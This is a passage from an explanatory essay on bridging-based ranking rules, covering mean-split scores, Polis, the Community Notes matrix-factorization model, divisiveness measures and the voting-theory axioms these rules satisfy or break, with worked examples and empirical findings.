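A comes second although all its approvers belong to group one and rank the four statements identically. They differ only in how far down that ranking they approve. Someone who approves all four statements and someone who approves only A and C count as disagreeing on half the statements. A member of group one who approves everything and a member of group two who approves D, B and C have opposite rankings, but their ballots differ only on A, so the score treats them as closer than the two people who share a ranking. If only disagreements between groups counted, D would win and A would score zero.

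Part of the problem is that only one of the four statements divides people along the group line. Adding another statement that everyone in group one and no one in group two approves would drop A below B, C and D on both scores. With two such statements added, B would win on the mean-split minimum, and with seven, D would win on pairwise disagreement. The mean-split scores would then agree with the fixed-group rules, because most of the splits would match the fixed groups. Whoever writes the statements therefore still influences the scores, even without fixed groups.

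Despite their added complexity, both scores rank the original four statements in the same order as approval voting: C, A, D, B, with approval totals of 66, 60, 56 and 55. Real ballots can test whether the match occurs only because the example is so small.

### French presidential elections

Blair and colleagues compared pairwise disagreement, the mean-split minimum and their version of Polis's method on approval ballots from two French presidential elections. The 2002 data cover 2,597 voters and 16 candidates, and the 2007 data cover 2,836 voters and 12 candidates. Every voter's full ballot was available, so any differences in the rankings come from the methods rather than from missing votes.

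In 2007 both new scores ranked Bayrou first, while the Polis method ranked him 11th. The Polis method's winner had lower approval than Bayrou (43% against 47%), and that winner's approvers also disagreed less with each other. In 2002 pairwise disagreement picked Lionel Jospin, who had 40% approval. The minimum and the Polis method both picked Jean-Pierre Chevènement, who had 30% approval but more varied approvers.

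The 2007 result is weaker evidence for pairwise disagreement than against Polis-style clustering. The comparison was based on candidates' approval and the average disagreement among their approvers. The pairwise disagreement score rises with each measure, so no other candidate could have beaten its winner on both.

The 2002 ranking also looks a lot like approval voting. The top five under pairwise disagreement were Jospin, Jacques Chirac, Bayrou, Chevènement and Noël Mamère, with approval rates of 40%, 36%, 33%, 30% and 29%. This is because the score uses the squared approval rate, and average disagreement among a candidate's approvers varied too little across the field, from roughly 0.22 to 0.30, to offset the difference between 30% and 40% approval. The minimum departed further from the approval order and ranked Chevènement first.

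The methods agreed more on three smaller sets of ballots, two from a poster competition in San Sebastián and one from a choice of tutorials at the Czech Technical University. All three methods picked the same winner in two of the sets. In the third, the Polis method chose a poster with lower approval and less varied approvers than the one the new scores chose.

### Missing votes

Platforms rarely have complete ballots, so the new scores must be estimated from incomplete ones. Blair and colleagues estimate each approval rate from the people who voted on both x and y, whereas Polis fills in missing votes with averages. They prove that their estimates approach the true scores as the number of voters grows, provided that people's chance of voting on a statement doesn't depend on who they are.

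For pairwise disagreement, their proof shows that it is enough to have

9,000 × ln(m/δ) / (ε²γ³)

voters. Here ε is the largest acceptable error, δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it, and γ is the smaller of two numbers: the lowest chance that a person votes on any statement, and the smallest share of voters on either side of any split. The number of statements enters only through a logarithm, so long lists cost little. But the formula is far too cautious to use for planning. With 54 statements, γ at 0.157, and a 5% chance of an error above 0.1, it calls for about 1.6 billion voters. The corresponding formula for the minimum calls for almost six million. Blair and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be out of reach for current platforms and rely on experiments instead.

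The experiments on the French data hid some of the votes and measured how well each method's recalculated ranking matched its ranking from the full ballots, with 5% to 95% of votes left visible and 20 trials at each level. With votes hidden at random, both new scores stayed close to their full-ballot rankings, while the Polis method's match became noticeably worse once fewer than half the votes remained. The gap widened when the hiding imitated how Polis chooses which comments to show. Pairwise disagreement was generally the best at recovering its own full-ballot winner. On the smaller poster and tutorial data, the Polis method came closer to the others but still trailed overall.

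This is good evidence that averaging over many splits is more stable than relying on one clustering. It doesn't show that the rankings are right, because each method was compared only with itself. The p-mean scores were also about equally stable, including p = 1, which is approval voting. A score that depends heavily on approval can therefore be stable without measuring disagreement well.

Blair and colleagues also applied the methods to a real Polis conversation about Seattle's $15 minimum wage, with 339 voters and 54 comments. Participants had cast only 15.7% of the possible votes. If they had voted on comments independently of each other, about eight people would have voted on any given pair, so the estimate for a single split is very rough. Each method chose a different comment:

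| Method | Top comment, in summary | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise disagreement | Income inequality needs action, and this is a good if imperfect start | 72% |
| Mean-split minimum | No business should be able to pay less than a livable wage | 63% |
| Polis method | Customers will have to pay more, and may spend less and go out less | 59% |

The comment chosen by the minimum had higher approval and more varied approvers than the one chosen by the Polis method. Blair and colleagues say it arguably looks the most bridging, judging by where its approvers fall on a one-dimensional map of opinion. But its text sounds like the case for one side, while the comment chosen by pairwise disagreement sounds more like a compromise. Blair and colleagues describe the exercise as descriptive only, since both the software and the participants influenced which votes were missing.

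### Polarization and diversity

Blair and colleagues point out that mean-split scores don't distinguish a population split into two hostile camps from one that holds many different opinions. Suppose four people approve x and also vote on statements P and Q. In the polarized case, two approve both P and Q, and the other two approve neither. In the diverse case, one approves both, one only P, one only Q, and one neither. P and Q each divide the four people two against two in both cases, so every mean-split rule gives x the same score. Telling the cases apart requires considering P and Q together, which election additivity rules out.

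Blair and colleagues suggest changing how the score measures disagreement between two people. They say Euclidean distance would favour statements that bridge a polarized population, but for approval ballots it does the opposite. The Euclidean distance between two ballots is the square root of the number of statements on which they differ, so it shrinks large disagreements more than small ones. Across the six pairs among the four people, the disagreements total eight in both cases, but their square roots total 5.7 in the polarized case and 6.8 in the diverse one. Squaring each pair's number of disagreements would favour the polarized case, by 16 to 12. Either change takes the score outside the mean-split family. *Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections* (2026) instead measures agreement, diversity and polarization separately for a whole set of ballots.

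The scores also treat approval and non-approval of y symmetrically, so if everyone reversed their vote on y, no other statement's score would change. This suits a claim that could just as well have been worded as its opposite, but it suits candidates less well, since two people who like the same candidate probably have more in common than two who dislike the same one. For such cases, Blair and colleagues propose the Jaccard distance, which ignores the options that neither person approves.

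They also recognize that the scores depend on the statements being a fair guide to people's real divisions. A platitude or an off-topic comment creates a split that counts as much in the average as any other. They expect moderators to remove most of these, and suggest that people or language models could rate how substantial each comment is and weight its split accordingly. Under pairwise disagreement, the factor w(1 − w) already gives little weight to near-unanimous platitudes, but it gives full weight to an off-topic comment that divides people evenly.

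### Measuring what divides people

In *Understanding Political Divisiveness using Online Participation data*, Navarrete, Macedo and colleagues (2022) use splits in the votes to find the proposals that divide people most. They ran two websites on which people chose and ranked policies from the 2022 French and Brazilian presidential campaigns. To measure how divisive a proposal x is, they take every other proposal y in turn, separate the people who prefer x to y from those who prefer y to x, and calculate the difference in x's popularity between the two groups. The divisiveness of x is the average of these differences over every y.

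In the French data, this measure had almost no correlation with popularity. A constituent assembly to found a Sixth Republic was the most divisive proposal and ranked 11th of 120 in popularity, while a pledge not to send French soldiers to Ukraine was nearly as divisive and ranked 89th. A proposal that everybody ranks last is neither divisive nor bridging, so bridging isn't simply the reverse of divisiveness. Blair and colleagues also use the same splits for every statement, whereas the divisiveness measure uses a separate set for each proposal.

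Navarrete and colleagues needed about 300,000 pairwise preferences to approximate the full divisiveness ranking as closely as 40,000 approximated the popularity ranking. Bridging scores are stable by contrast, which suggests that much of their stability comes from the approval they include.

In the four-statement example, rankings show a conflict that was only partly visible in the approval ballots. The two groups take opposite sides on every pair of statements. The Borda count scores an option by how many others it beats. With that count scaled to run from 0 to 1, A and D each have a divisiveness of 1, the maximum, while B and C each have 1/3. A is also the runner-up under both mean-split scores.

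Colley, Grandi and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Controlling Divisiveness in Rank Aggregation*, add a weight for the sizes of the two sides. At full strength it is 4w(1 − w), the same weight as in pairwise disagreement. In their example, nine of ten voters rank one option first and the tenth ranks it last, while half the voters rank another option second and half rank it second to last. Without the weight, the first option has the maximum divisiveness of 1 and the second has 0.49. With the weight, the first falls to 0.36, below the second at 0.41. The mean-split minimum has no such weight, which is why one person's vote on a fringe statement can affect it so much.

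The axioms for divisiveness conflict. In *On the Difficulty of Measuring Divisiveness of Proposals under Ranked Preferences*, Endriss (2025) considers two voters, one who ranks a over b over c and one who ranks c over b over a. Both put b in the middle, so b shouldn't count as most divisive. By symmetry, a and c must then tie as most divisive. But b is next to a in both rankings, and a rule that treats such neighbours alike shouldn't select a and c without b. No rule that treats voters and proposals symmetrically can meet both conditions on every profile. Endriss leaves the case of approval ballots open, so the result doesn't apply directly to the mean-split scores.

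Endriss also asks why a measure should use only the splits that particular comparisons produce. One could instead average over every possible way of dividing the voters in two, perhaps by sampling, since 100 people allow more than 10²⁹ divisions. For bridging, however, giving all those divisions equal weight would produce the same ranking as approval voting. Any two approvers would land on opposite sides as often as any other two, whether they agreed about everything or nothing, so the score would depend only on how many approvers a statement had.

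## Bridging by a statistical model: what the Community Notes score measures

Community Notes places every rater and every note on a single line and works out their positions from the ratings, so it needs neither fixed groups nor a separate split for each option. The program began in 2021 as Birdwatch on Twitter, now X. Contributors rate one another's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the software codes as 1, 0.5 and 0. At first, a note needed helpful ratings from 84% of its raters. In early 2022 a statistical model replaced that rule.

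### The model

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, predict the rating that rater u gives note n as

predicted rating = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

- μ is the overall mean, the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- i(u) is the rater intercept, which is higher for lenient raters.
- i(n) is the note intercept, which serves as the note's score.
- f(u) is the rater's viewpoint and f(n) is the note's slant, both positions on the same line.

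The last term raises the prediction when the rater and note are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. Recommender systems use the same kind of model to predict what each user will like. Community Notes discards the personal part of the prediction and keeps the note intercept.

The software chooses the values that minimize the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each intercept and 0.03 times the square of each viewpoint and slant. Because the penalty is five times as heavy on intercepts, the model explains ratings by viewpoint where it can. A note with an intercept of at least 0.40 appears publicly, one at −0.08 or below counts as not helpful, and anything in between needs more ratings.

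The original procedure fitted the model twice. The first fit left out notes with fewer than five ratings and raters who had made fewer than ten, and gave each note a provisional label. The software then removed authors with poor records and raters whose early ratings matched those labels less than 66% of the time, and fitted the model again. This filter removed about half of the raters and ratings.

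Much of this design is still in use. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) report in *Two Fault Lines* that penalties of 0.15 and 0.03 match X's open-source code. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) ran the official code of May 2026, which still computes a note intercept with the core model. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) also give the 0.40 threshold in *Auditing the Auditors*, but they put the lower cut-off at −0.05 and caution that the production system has changed over time.

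The live system adds checks to the core model. Andreou and Sirivianos list separate models for topics and for groups of users, minimum numbers of helpful ratings, filters on raters and on the tags they attach, and a requirement that a note's slant stay between −0.5 and 0.5. A note can therefore score above 0.40 in the core model and still not appear.

### Which voting rule is it?

An idealized case, simpler than the live system, makes the core model easier to compare with the other rules. Suppose that all raters are equally lenient, that half have a viewpoint fixed at +1 and half at −1, and that each note has enough ratings to make the penalties negligible. Let a₁ and a₂ be the two sides' approval rates for a note. The best fit predicts each side's rate exactly:

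μ + i(n) + f(n) = a₁

μ + i(n) − f(n) = a₂

Adding the equations and halving gives μ + i(n) = (a₁ + a₂)/2. Since μ is the same for every note, ranking notes by intercept is the same as ranking them by the plain average of the two sides' approval rates. Subtracting the equations shows that the slant is half the difference between the rates.

A note approved by everyone on one side and nobody on the other averages 0.5, and so does a note approved by half of each side. The minimum rule gives the first 0 and the second 0.5. In this idealized case, the Community Notes score doesn't reward evenly spread support, because extra approval on one side fully makes up for missing approval on the other.

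The threshold excludes notes that only one side supports. If μ is 0.5, an intercept of 0.40 requires the two sides' rates to average 0.90. Neither rate can exceed 1, so each must be at least 0.80. In general, requiring an average of t guarantees each side a rate of at least 2t − 1, which falls to zero when t is one half. Lowering the threshold would therefore weaken the bridging requirement as well as let more notes through.

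With negligible penalties, the same equations hold when the sides differ in size. In the four-statement example, with group one at +1 and group two at −1, C and D score highest at 0.60, followed by B at 0.55 and A at 0.50. Each group contributes half the score, so one approval from the smaller group counts 1.5 times as much as one from the larger. All four statements fall well short of the threshold, since even C and D are less than 0.04 above the average of the four.

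Two descriptions of the algorithm can both be right. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, explain that agreement between people who usually disagree carries more weight. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, show that once the other terms are fixed, the note intercept is an equally weighted average of the ratings, with each rater's leniency and viewpoint subtracted, pulled slightly towards zero. The adjusted ratings count equally, but the adjustment depends on a slant estimated from the same ratings, which gives members of an outnumbered side more influence on the result.

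### Who counts as neutral

The note intercept is the approval the model expects, relative to μ, from a rater of average leniency whose viewpoint is zero. But the ratings don't determine where zero lies. If we add a constant c to every viewpoint and subtract c × f(n) from every note intercept, the prediction becomes

μ + i(u) + i(n) − c × f(n) + (f(u) + c) × f(n)

The two terms containing c cancel, so every prediction stays the same while the scores change. In the idealized version of the four-statement example, moving the zero point has these effects on μ + i(n):

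| Viewpoint treated as neutral | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, group two's position | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 0, midway between the groups | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.2, the average rater | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| +1, group one's position | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

All four rows fit the votes equally well. D wins if neutral lies on group two's side of the midpoint, C wins if it lies between the midpoint and 0.5, and A wins if it lies beyond 0.5. B, which both groups approve at the same rate, never wins. When neutral is at 0.2, the scores equal the approval totals, so the model becomes approval voting.

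The penalties have to determine the neutral point. The penalty on viewpoints is smallest when they average zero, which pulls the neutral point towards the average rater and the result towards approval voting. The penalty on note intercepts pulls the neutral point towards whatever position makes those intercepts smallest overall. The fitted neutral point is a compromise between the two, and it depends on who has joined the program. Alimohammadi and colleagues reconstructed raters' viewpoints from 2022 and estimated that 58.4% were on the majority side before a policy change that September, close to the 60/40 split in the example. A neutral viewpoint in this model is one that is central among contributors, who may not resemble the public.

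So far, everyone has voted on everything. On the real platform the raters of a note select themselves, and here the model does something approval voting can't. In the idealized case, still without penalties, a standard property of least squares gives

μ + i(n) = the note's average rating − f(n) × the average viewpoint of its raters

If the raters' viewpoints average zero, the second term is zero and the score is the plain approval rate. If a left-leaning note attracts mostly left-leaning raters, the term is positive and the score drops below that rate, which corrects for the uneven turnout.

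The correction is strongest when all the raters come from one side. If μ is 0.5 and every rater of a note has viewpoint +1 and approves it, the ratings imply that i(n) + f(n) should be about 0.5 but don't determine how to divide that amount. The model penalizes squared intercepts five times as heavily as squared slants, so the smallest total penalty comes from giving one-sixth to the intercept and five-sixths to the slant. The note scores about 0.08 and stays hidden. If the same number of raters, split equally between the two sides, all approved the note, its intercept would approach 0.5. Wojcik and colleagues say the heavier intercept penalty is why a high score requires approval from varied viewpoints, which is correct in this case.

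A newcomer's estimated viewpoint also starts near zero, and the penalty keeps it there until they have rated enough notes. Goyal and colleagues call this both a strength and a vulnerability, because it prevents wild guesses from sparse data but also treats partisan newcomers as neutral.

### One line of disagreement or two

Blair and colleagues object to fixed groups because people divide differently on different issues, and the same objection applies to a single dimension. Wojcik and colleagues used one dimension because their data were sparse. Adding a second reduced the typical error on held-out ratings only from 0.076 to 0.073, and they expected to add dimensions as the program grew. Goyal and colleagues still defend using one, because a single dimension explains over 83% of the variation in US congressional votes and a typical rater scores fewer than 1% of notes, so extra dimensions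 may fit noise.

Andreou and Sirivianos tested this on far more data, refitting the model on 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes by 1.07 million raters. For the main comparison, they held back 2% of the 55.7 million ratings in a later release and tried to predict them. With intercepts alone, the error was 0.377 on the scale from 0 to 1. Adding one dimension reduced it to 0.309, two to 0.290, and three to 0.289. When they shuffled the ratings, the extra dimensions gave no improvement.

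A second dimension could merely reflect a note's topic. A test to rule this out used raters' positions, estimated from eight other topics, to predict their ratings of notes on COVID and Ukraine. The second dimension reduced the error by 0.064 for COVID and 0.070 for Ukraine, more than the first dimension did for either topic.

This is strong evidence that one dimension leaves out real disagreement. The meaning of the second dimension is less certain. Andreou and Sirivianos interpreted the first as left against right and the second as trust in institutions, but they measured neither directly. Part of the second may reflect region or language, and the dimension that predicted the COVID and Ukraine ratings didn't clearly match the one they had labelled institutional trust.

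They also looked at notes that barely divided raters on the first line and had at least 100 ratings. X had published 71.5% of the fifth that were least divisive on the second line, but only 11.7% of the most divisive fifth. The notes in the most divisive fifth also had low intercepts in the two-dimensional fit, so adding a dimension while keeping the present rule would not get them published. Their low publication rate therefore does not show that X is wrongly hiding notes that bridge left and right. Requiring agreement across both lines would be stricter than the current rule, and requiring it across either one would be looser. Andreou and Sirivianos leave that choice open. Better prediction can't settle it, because it concerns which disagreements a note ought to bridge.

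### How long a verdict lasts

X keeps recalculating scores as ratings arrive. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) covers 437,396 notes and 35 million ratings from late 2022 to July 2024. Only 43,782 of the notes appeared publicly, and 13,202 of those (30.2%) later lost their helpful status and disappeared. Notes on health and politics, and notes on posts by influential users, were more likely to disappear.

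Some change is expected with small samples. Goyal and colleagues took notes from October 2024 that eventually received at least 200 ratings and compared early estimates of the note intercept with the model's estimates a few days later. The errors they report imply a correlation between the early and later estimates of about 0.5 after the first ten ratings, 0.8 after 40, and 0.94 after 160.

But publication also changes who votes and how. Chuai and colleagues compared ratings just before and after a note appeared, using past ratings to sort raters by their similarity to its author. After publication, the number of ratings jumped, similar raters became more supportive, and dissimilar raters became more negative. The shift among dissimilar raters in particular seems to have contributed to notes disappearing.

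The idealized model helps interpret this finding. If a crowd arrives from one side but approves the note at the same rate as earlier raters from that side, neither side's approval rate changes, so the score doesn't change either. The score falls when the newcomers approve the note less often than earlier raters with the same viewpoint, because the correction for viewpoint adjusts for uneven turnout but not for a change in how one side judges the note.

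### Is agreement across a divide evidence of quality?

Another defence of bridging concerns accuracy rather than trust between groups. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, one of the designers recalls wanting notes that would be found helpful "even by people who normally disagree". If two people have opposite biases, bias might explain why either one approves a note, but it explains poorly why both do. Their agreement suggests that the note has some merit they can both see.

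As an invented example, suppose that among notes that suit group one's politics, members of group one approve 95% of the sound ones and 80% of the unsound ones, while members of group two approve 60% and 10%. An approval from group one then multiplies the odds that such a note is sound by about 1.2, and an approval from group two multiplies them by 6. If people judge independently, two approvals from group one multiply the odds by only about 1.4, while one from each group multiplies them by about 7.

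Two approvals from group two would be even stronger evidence, multiplying the odds by 36. The evidence comes from the reluctant side, and variety matters only because it ensures that someone reluctant is included when nobody knows beforehand which side that will be. This supports requiring substantial approval from each side more than it supports an average, in which enthusiasm on one side can replace approval on the other. The epistemic case for Community Notes therefore depends heavily on its threshold.

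Wojcik and colleagues tested the selected notes in surveys of Twitter users. In December 2021 they showed 7,387 people potentially misleading tweets, some with notes and some without. Notes chosen by the new kind of model made people 41% less likely to agree with the tweet, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the old supermajority rule. Democrats rated the new selection about three percentage points more helpful than the baselines, and Republicans rated it about ten points more helpful.

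The researchers used that survey to choose their algorithm, and choosing this way tends to overstate how well the chosen algorithm performs. In a new survey of 15,935 people the following April, the reduction was 26%, but there was no supermajority selection to compare it with. Both surveys measured whether notes changed people's minds about posts that contributors had already flagged, so a persuasive but mistaken note could do well.

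Bertani and colleagues tested whether note quality improved after the switch. Ten outside evaluators judged each of 160 notes, 80 from before the switch and 80 from after. The later notes scored higher on average, 28.8 against 15.5, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155). The comparison is also a weak test of the selection rule because the notes were a random sample of all notes, whether or not the algorithm had chosen them. Their average quality therefore depends mostly on what people wrote.

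### Shared errors

Biases shared by both groups don't cancel the way opposite biases do. If both groups believe the same falsehood, both will approve a note that repeats it, and the note intercept will reflect both the note's quality and the appeal of the shared mistake. More ratings from the same population can't separate the two. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledge that large groups may rate a misleading note as helpful because it fits what they already believe.

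The argument also assumes that people judge independently. So does Condorcet's jury theorem, the classic result that majority decisions by fairly competent judges become more reliable as the group grows, and Goyal and colleagues observe that the theorem's assumptions rarely hold in politics. Community Notes may itself weaken independence through Rating Impact, a score introduced in September 2022 that rises when a contributor's ratings match a note's eventual status and falls when they don't. New contributors need a high enough score before they can write notes.

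Alimohammadi and colleagues compared ratings before and after this change. The minority side's share of raters fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and the average distance of its viewpoints from zero fell from 0.52 to 0.41. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and how well their viewpoints matched the notes' slant dropped from 0.79 to 0.53. They interpret this as minority raters learning to vote with the expected result. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, and Twitter changed owners that same October.

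Bertani and colleagues also found that viewpoints became less divided after the switch to bridging, but they see this as a possible sign that people had begun to judge notes across party lines. Rating Impact can't explain the decline in division, because most of their data come from before it was introduced. Still, both interpretations matter for the epistemic argument, because raters move towards the centre of the model whether they look past their politics or guess the winning answer, and their agreement is good evidence of quality only if they look past their politics.

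Proposals to weight raters by reliability have a similar problem. Alimohammadi and colleagues would give more influence to raters whose ratings differ from the model's predictions by a steady amount, even if they disagree with the majority. Goyal and colleagues warn that such weighting favours the most partisan raters, because they are the most predictable. Their own method gives more weight to people whose ratings, once the effect of viewpoint is removed, track the model's estimates of note quality. It needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the standard model's accuracy, but each model's accuracy was measured against its own later estimates. If the contributors share a mistake, this method would reduce the influence of anyone who recognized it.

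### Truths that one side rejects

An accurate note can also fail because one side won't accept it. If everyone in group one and a tenth of group two approve it, its average in the idealized case is 0.55, far below the average needed to pass the threshold. If group two would have rejected the note whether or not it was accurate, their disapproval isn't evidence about its accuracy, but the score still counts it in full.

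Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a note refuting an unsupported claim that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine disguised as vitamin shots. The note gained helpful status within about three hours. The account that had posted the claim then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote the note down, and the note lost its helpful status within about a day. Such a campaign is strategic voting, but sincere disbelief on one side would affect the score in the same way.

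Publication rates are lowest on topics where opposing sides are most likely to dispute the facts. In Andreou and Sirivianos's data, X published 27.2% of notes on scams and fraud, but 6.7% on immigration and 6.3% on Israel and Gaza. Notes on the contested topics may be worse on average, so the gap doesn't measure how many accurate notes went unpublished. Wojcik and colleagues chose to miss some good notes rather than publish bad ones. A published note therefore has some evidence in its favour, but the absence of one is very weak evidence that a post is accurate.

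## Which axioms bridging satisfies and which it breaks

Axioms test how well a bridging rule treats voters and options, which is a separate question from whether a high score is good evidence about a note. This section compares three bridging rules with approval voting, the natural benchmark because theorists have studied its properties in detail. The rules are the minimum and product rules, which use groups labelled in advance, and pairwise disagreement. To score an option by pairwise disagreement, it is enough to count the options on which each pair of its approvers disagrees and add up the counts. Except where a source is named, the small profiles below are invented and their scores are computed from the rules' definitions.

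All four rules satisfy neutrality, which means that swapping the names of two options swaps their scores and changes nothing else. The rules differ on almost every other axiom.

### Anonymity

A rule is anonymous if any two people can exchange ballots without changing the result. Approval voting is anonymous because it counts only total approvals. Under the fixed-group rules, an exchange is guaranteed to leave the result unchanged only if both people belong to the same group. One approval moves the rate of a group of 40 by 2.5 percentage points and the rate of a group of 60 by about 1.7, so the effect of a ballot depends on which group it comes from.

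Suppose 30 of the 60 people in group one and 19 of the 40 in group two approve x, while 29 and 20 approve z, so each option has 49 approvals. Option z wins under the minimum rule, because its lowest approval rate is 48.3% against 47.5% for x, and under the product rule, with 580 cross-group pairs to 570. Now someone in group one who approves only x exchanges ballots with someone in group two who approves only z. This changes the counts to 29 and 20 for x and 30 and 19 for z, so x wins under both rules, even though the 100 ballots are the same as before.

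Pairwise disagreement satisfies anonymity, as every mean-split score must. Polis may violate it, because the order in which votes arrive affects the groups, so the scores could change if an early and a late voter exchanged ballots. If the software clustered the final votes only once, the two voters would exchange groups as well, and the scores would stay the same.

Anonymity is also a weaker requirement than equal influence. Under the product rule with computed groups, a vote in a small cluster changes its group's rate more than a vote in a large cluster does. Anonymity guarantees only that anyone else casting the same votes would have had the same influence.

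### Unanimity and dominance

If everyone who approves z also approves x, then x should score at least as high as z. Blair and colleagues build this requirement into their idea of approval, and all four rules satisfy it. With fixed groups, x's approval rate is at least as high as z's in every group, so the minimum and product of its rates are also at least as high. Under pairwise disagreement, every pair of people counted for z is also counted for x. The requirement implies that no option can beat one that everybody approves.

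An option that everyone approves can still tie with one that nobody approves. If all 100 people cast the same ballot, no two people disagree, so every option's pairwise disagreement score is zero. Economists call the axiom that forbids such ties weak Pareto, and the other three rules satisfy it.

This failure occurs only when all the ballots are identical, because a single disagreement about any option gives the unanimous option a positive score. When voters agree on everything, there is nothing to bridge and the options tie, but a platform could easily break the tie by approval.

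A stricter version of dominance requires x to score strictly higher than z when it has all of z's approvers and at least one more. Pairwise disagreement meets this requirement if z has at least one approver, because the additional person disagrees with that approver about z, which adds to x's count. The minimum rule can fail it, because extra approvers don't raise the score when they belong to a group whose approval rate is already above the lowest. Under the product rule, extra approvers raise the score unless some group has no one who approves x, in which case both options score zero.

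### Majorities

The majority criterion requires an option to win if more than half the voters rank it first. In the four-statement example, sixty people rank A first, and none of the four rules picks it. Approval voting fails the criterion because its ballots don't record which of several approved options a person likes best.

The comparison changes if people have dichotomous preferences, meaning that they like all the options they approve equally and dislike all the others equally. Peters (2021), in *Approval Voting*, proves that the approval winner then never loses a head-to-head contest. If more people preferred some option z to the winner x than preferred x to z, more people would approve z but not x than x but not z, so z would have more approvals than x.

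Bridging rules don't provide this guarantee either. Suppose all sixty people in group one approve A, six of them also approve D, and four people in group two approve only D. Fifty-four people prefer A to D and four prefer D to A. But D wins under both fixed-group rules, with ten approvals to A's sixty, because nobody in group two approves A.

Pairwise disagreement would pick A in that case, but it can also overrule a majority. If sixty people approve only x and the other forty approve z, with half of those forty also approving t, then x scores zero because its approvers all vote alike. Among z's approvers, 20 × 20 = 400 pairs disagree about t, so z wins. This result is stranger than D's victory, because D had some support on both sides of a recognized divide, whereas z's approvers are all on the same side of the main contest and disagree only about t.

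With only two options, pairwise disagreement is almost majority rule. The approvers of x can disagree only about z, so x's score is the number of people who approve both options multiplied by the number who approve only x. Likewise, z's score is the number who approve both multiplied by the number who approve only z. If at least one person approves both, the option with more approvals wins. If nobody does, the two options tie at zero, even when 99 people approve x and one approves z. By May's theorem, any rule that treats all voters equally and all options equally, but differs from majority rule, must sometimes fail to respond to extra support.

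### Reinforcement

Suppose two towns vote separately on the same options and x wins in both. Reinforcement, also called consistency, requires x to win when the towns pool their ballots. More exactly, if any options win in both towns, those options and no others must win the pooled vote. Approval voting satisfies this because each option's pooled approval total is the sum of its totals in the two towns.

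The minimum and the product both violate it. In this example each town has ten people from each group:

| Option | East (group one, group two) | West (group one, group two) | Pooled (group one, group two) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 5 of 10, 5 of 10 | 5 of 10, 5 of 10 | 10 of 20, 10 of 20 |
| z | 2 of 10, 10 of 10 | 10 of 10, 2 of 10 | 12 of 20, 12 of 20 |

In each town, x has a minimum of 0.5 and a product of 0.25, while z has 0.2 for both, so x wins both towns. In the pooled vote, z has a rate of 0.6 in both groups, so it wins with a minimum of 0.6 and a product of 0.36. Under approval voting, z wins each town by 12 to 10 and the pooled vote by 24 to 20.

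Counting pairs explains the reversal under the product rule. Within the two towns, z has 20 + 20 = 40 pairs of approvers from different groups, and x has 25 + 25 = 50. Pooling adds pairs with one person from East and one from West, which neither town's result included. It adds 104 such pairs for z but only 50 for x, because z's ten approvers from group two in East can now be matched with its ten from group one in West.

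Pairwise disagreement also counts pairs and fails for the same reason. In East, three people approve only z, one approves only x, and one approves x and s. West is the same except that the three supporters of z also approve t. In each town, the supporters of z vote alike and the two supporters of x disagree about s, so x wins 1 to 0. In the pooled vote, nine pairs of z's supporters disagree about t and four pairs of x's supporters disagree about s, so z wins 9 to 4.

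### Why reinforcement leads to approval voting

Reinforcement is a strong demand, and it does much of the work in the theorems that single out approval voting. Brandl and Peters (2022), in *Approval voting under dichotomous preferences*, give eight such characterizations, and every one of them uses it. Their base theorem combines it with two mild axioms:

- **Faithfulness.** If there is only one voter, the winners are exactly the options that voter approves.
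- **Disjoint equality.** If there are two voters and they approve no option in common, the winners are all the options that either of them approves.

Approval voting is the only rule for approval ballots that satisfies all three. Peters gives a short proof. Suppose some rule satisfies them but selects z and not x, which has the most approvals. Add a partner to the electorate for each voter who doesn't approve both x and z. A voter who approves x but not z gets a partner who approves only z, a voter who approves z but not x gets a partner who approves only x, and a voter who approves neither gets a partner who approves exactly those two.

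Each voter and their partner have no approvals in common, so x and z both win in every such pair by disjoint equality. By faithfulness, both also win for each voter without a partner. By reinforcement, x and z must then both win in the enlarged electorate.

The same electorate can also be divided into the original voters and the partners. Since x has at least as many approvals as z, at least as many partners approve only z as approve only x. Pairing these partners off and applying the axioms again shows that z is a winner among the partners. Since z is also a winner among the original voters, reinforcement implies that the winners of the enlarged electorate are the options that win in both groups. x isn't one of them, because the original voters didn't elect it. This contradicts the first result, so the rule must select x. A similar argument shows that it selects only approval winners.

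The theorem gives another proof that the product rule breaks reinforcement. With Polis's correction for small numbers, a group with no voters has a rate of 1/2 for every option. A lone voter's approved options then score 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 and the rest score 1/6, so the rule is faithful. It also satisfies disjoint equality, whether or not the two voters belong to the same group. Since the rule satisfies both axioms but isn't approval voting, the theorem implies that it breaks reinforcement.

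Pairwise disagreement isn't even faithful. A single voter can't disagree with anyone, so all the options tie at zero, including those the voter rejects. This wouldn't matter in a real consultation, since a bridging rule has nothing to measure with only one voter.

Other axioms can replace disjoint equality. Nathan (2023), in *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting*, sets out an older theorem that uses cancellation, which says that all options tie when all have equally many approvals. This rules out bridging directly, because a rule that satisfies cancellation can't distinguish B from D if each has 55 approvals, however differently the two groups supply them. Peters also lists versions that combine reinforcement, faithfulness, anonymity and neutrality with just one more axiom, such as independence of clones or strategyproofness.

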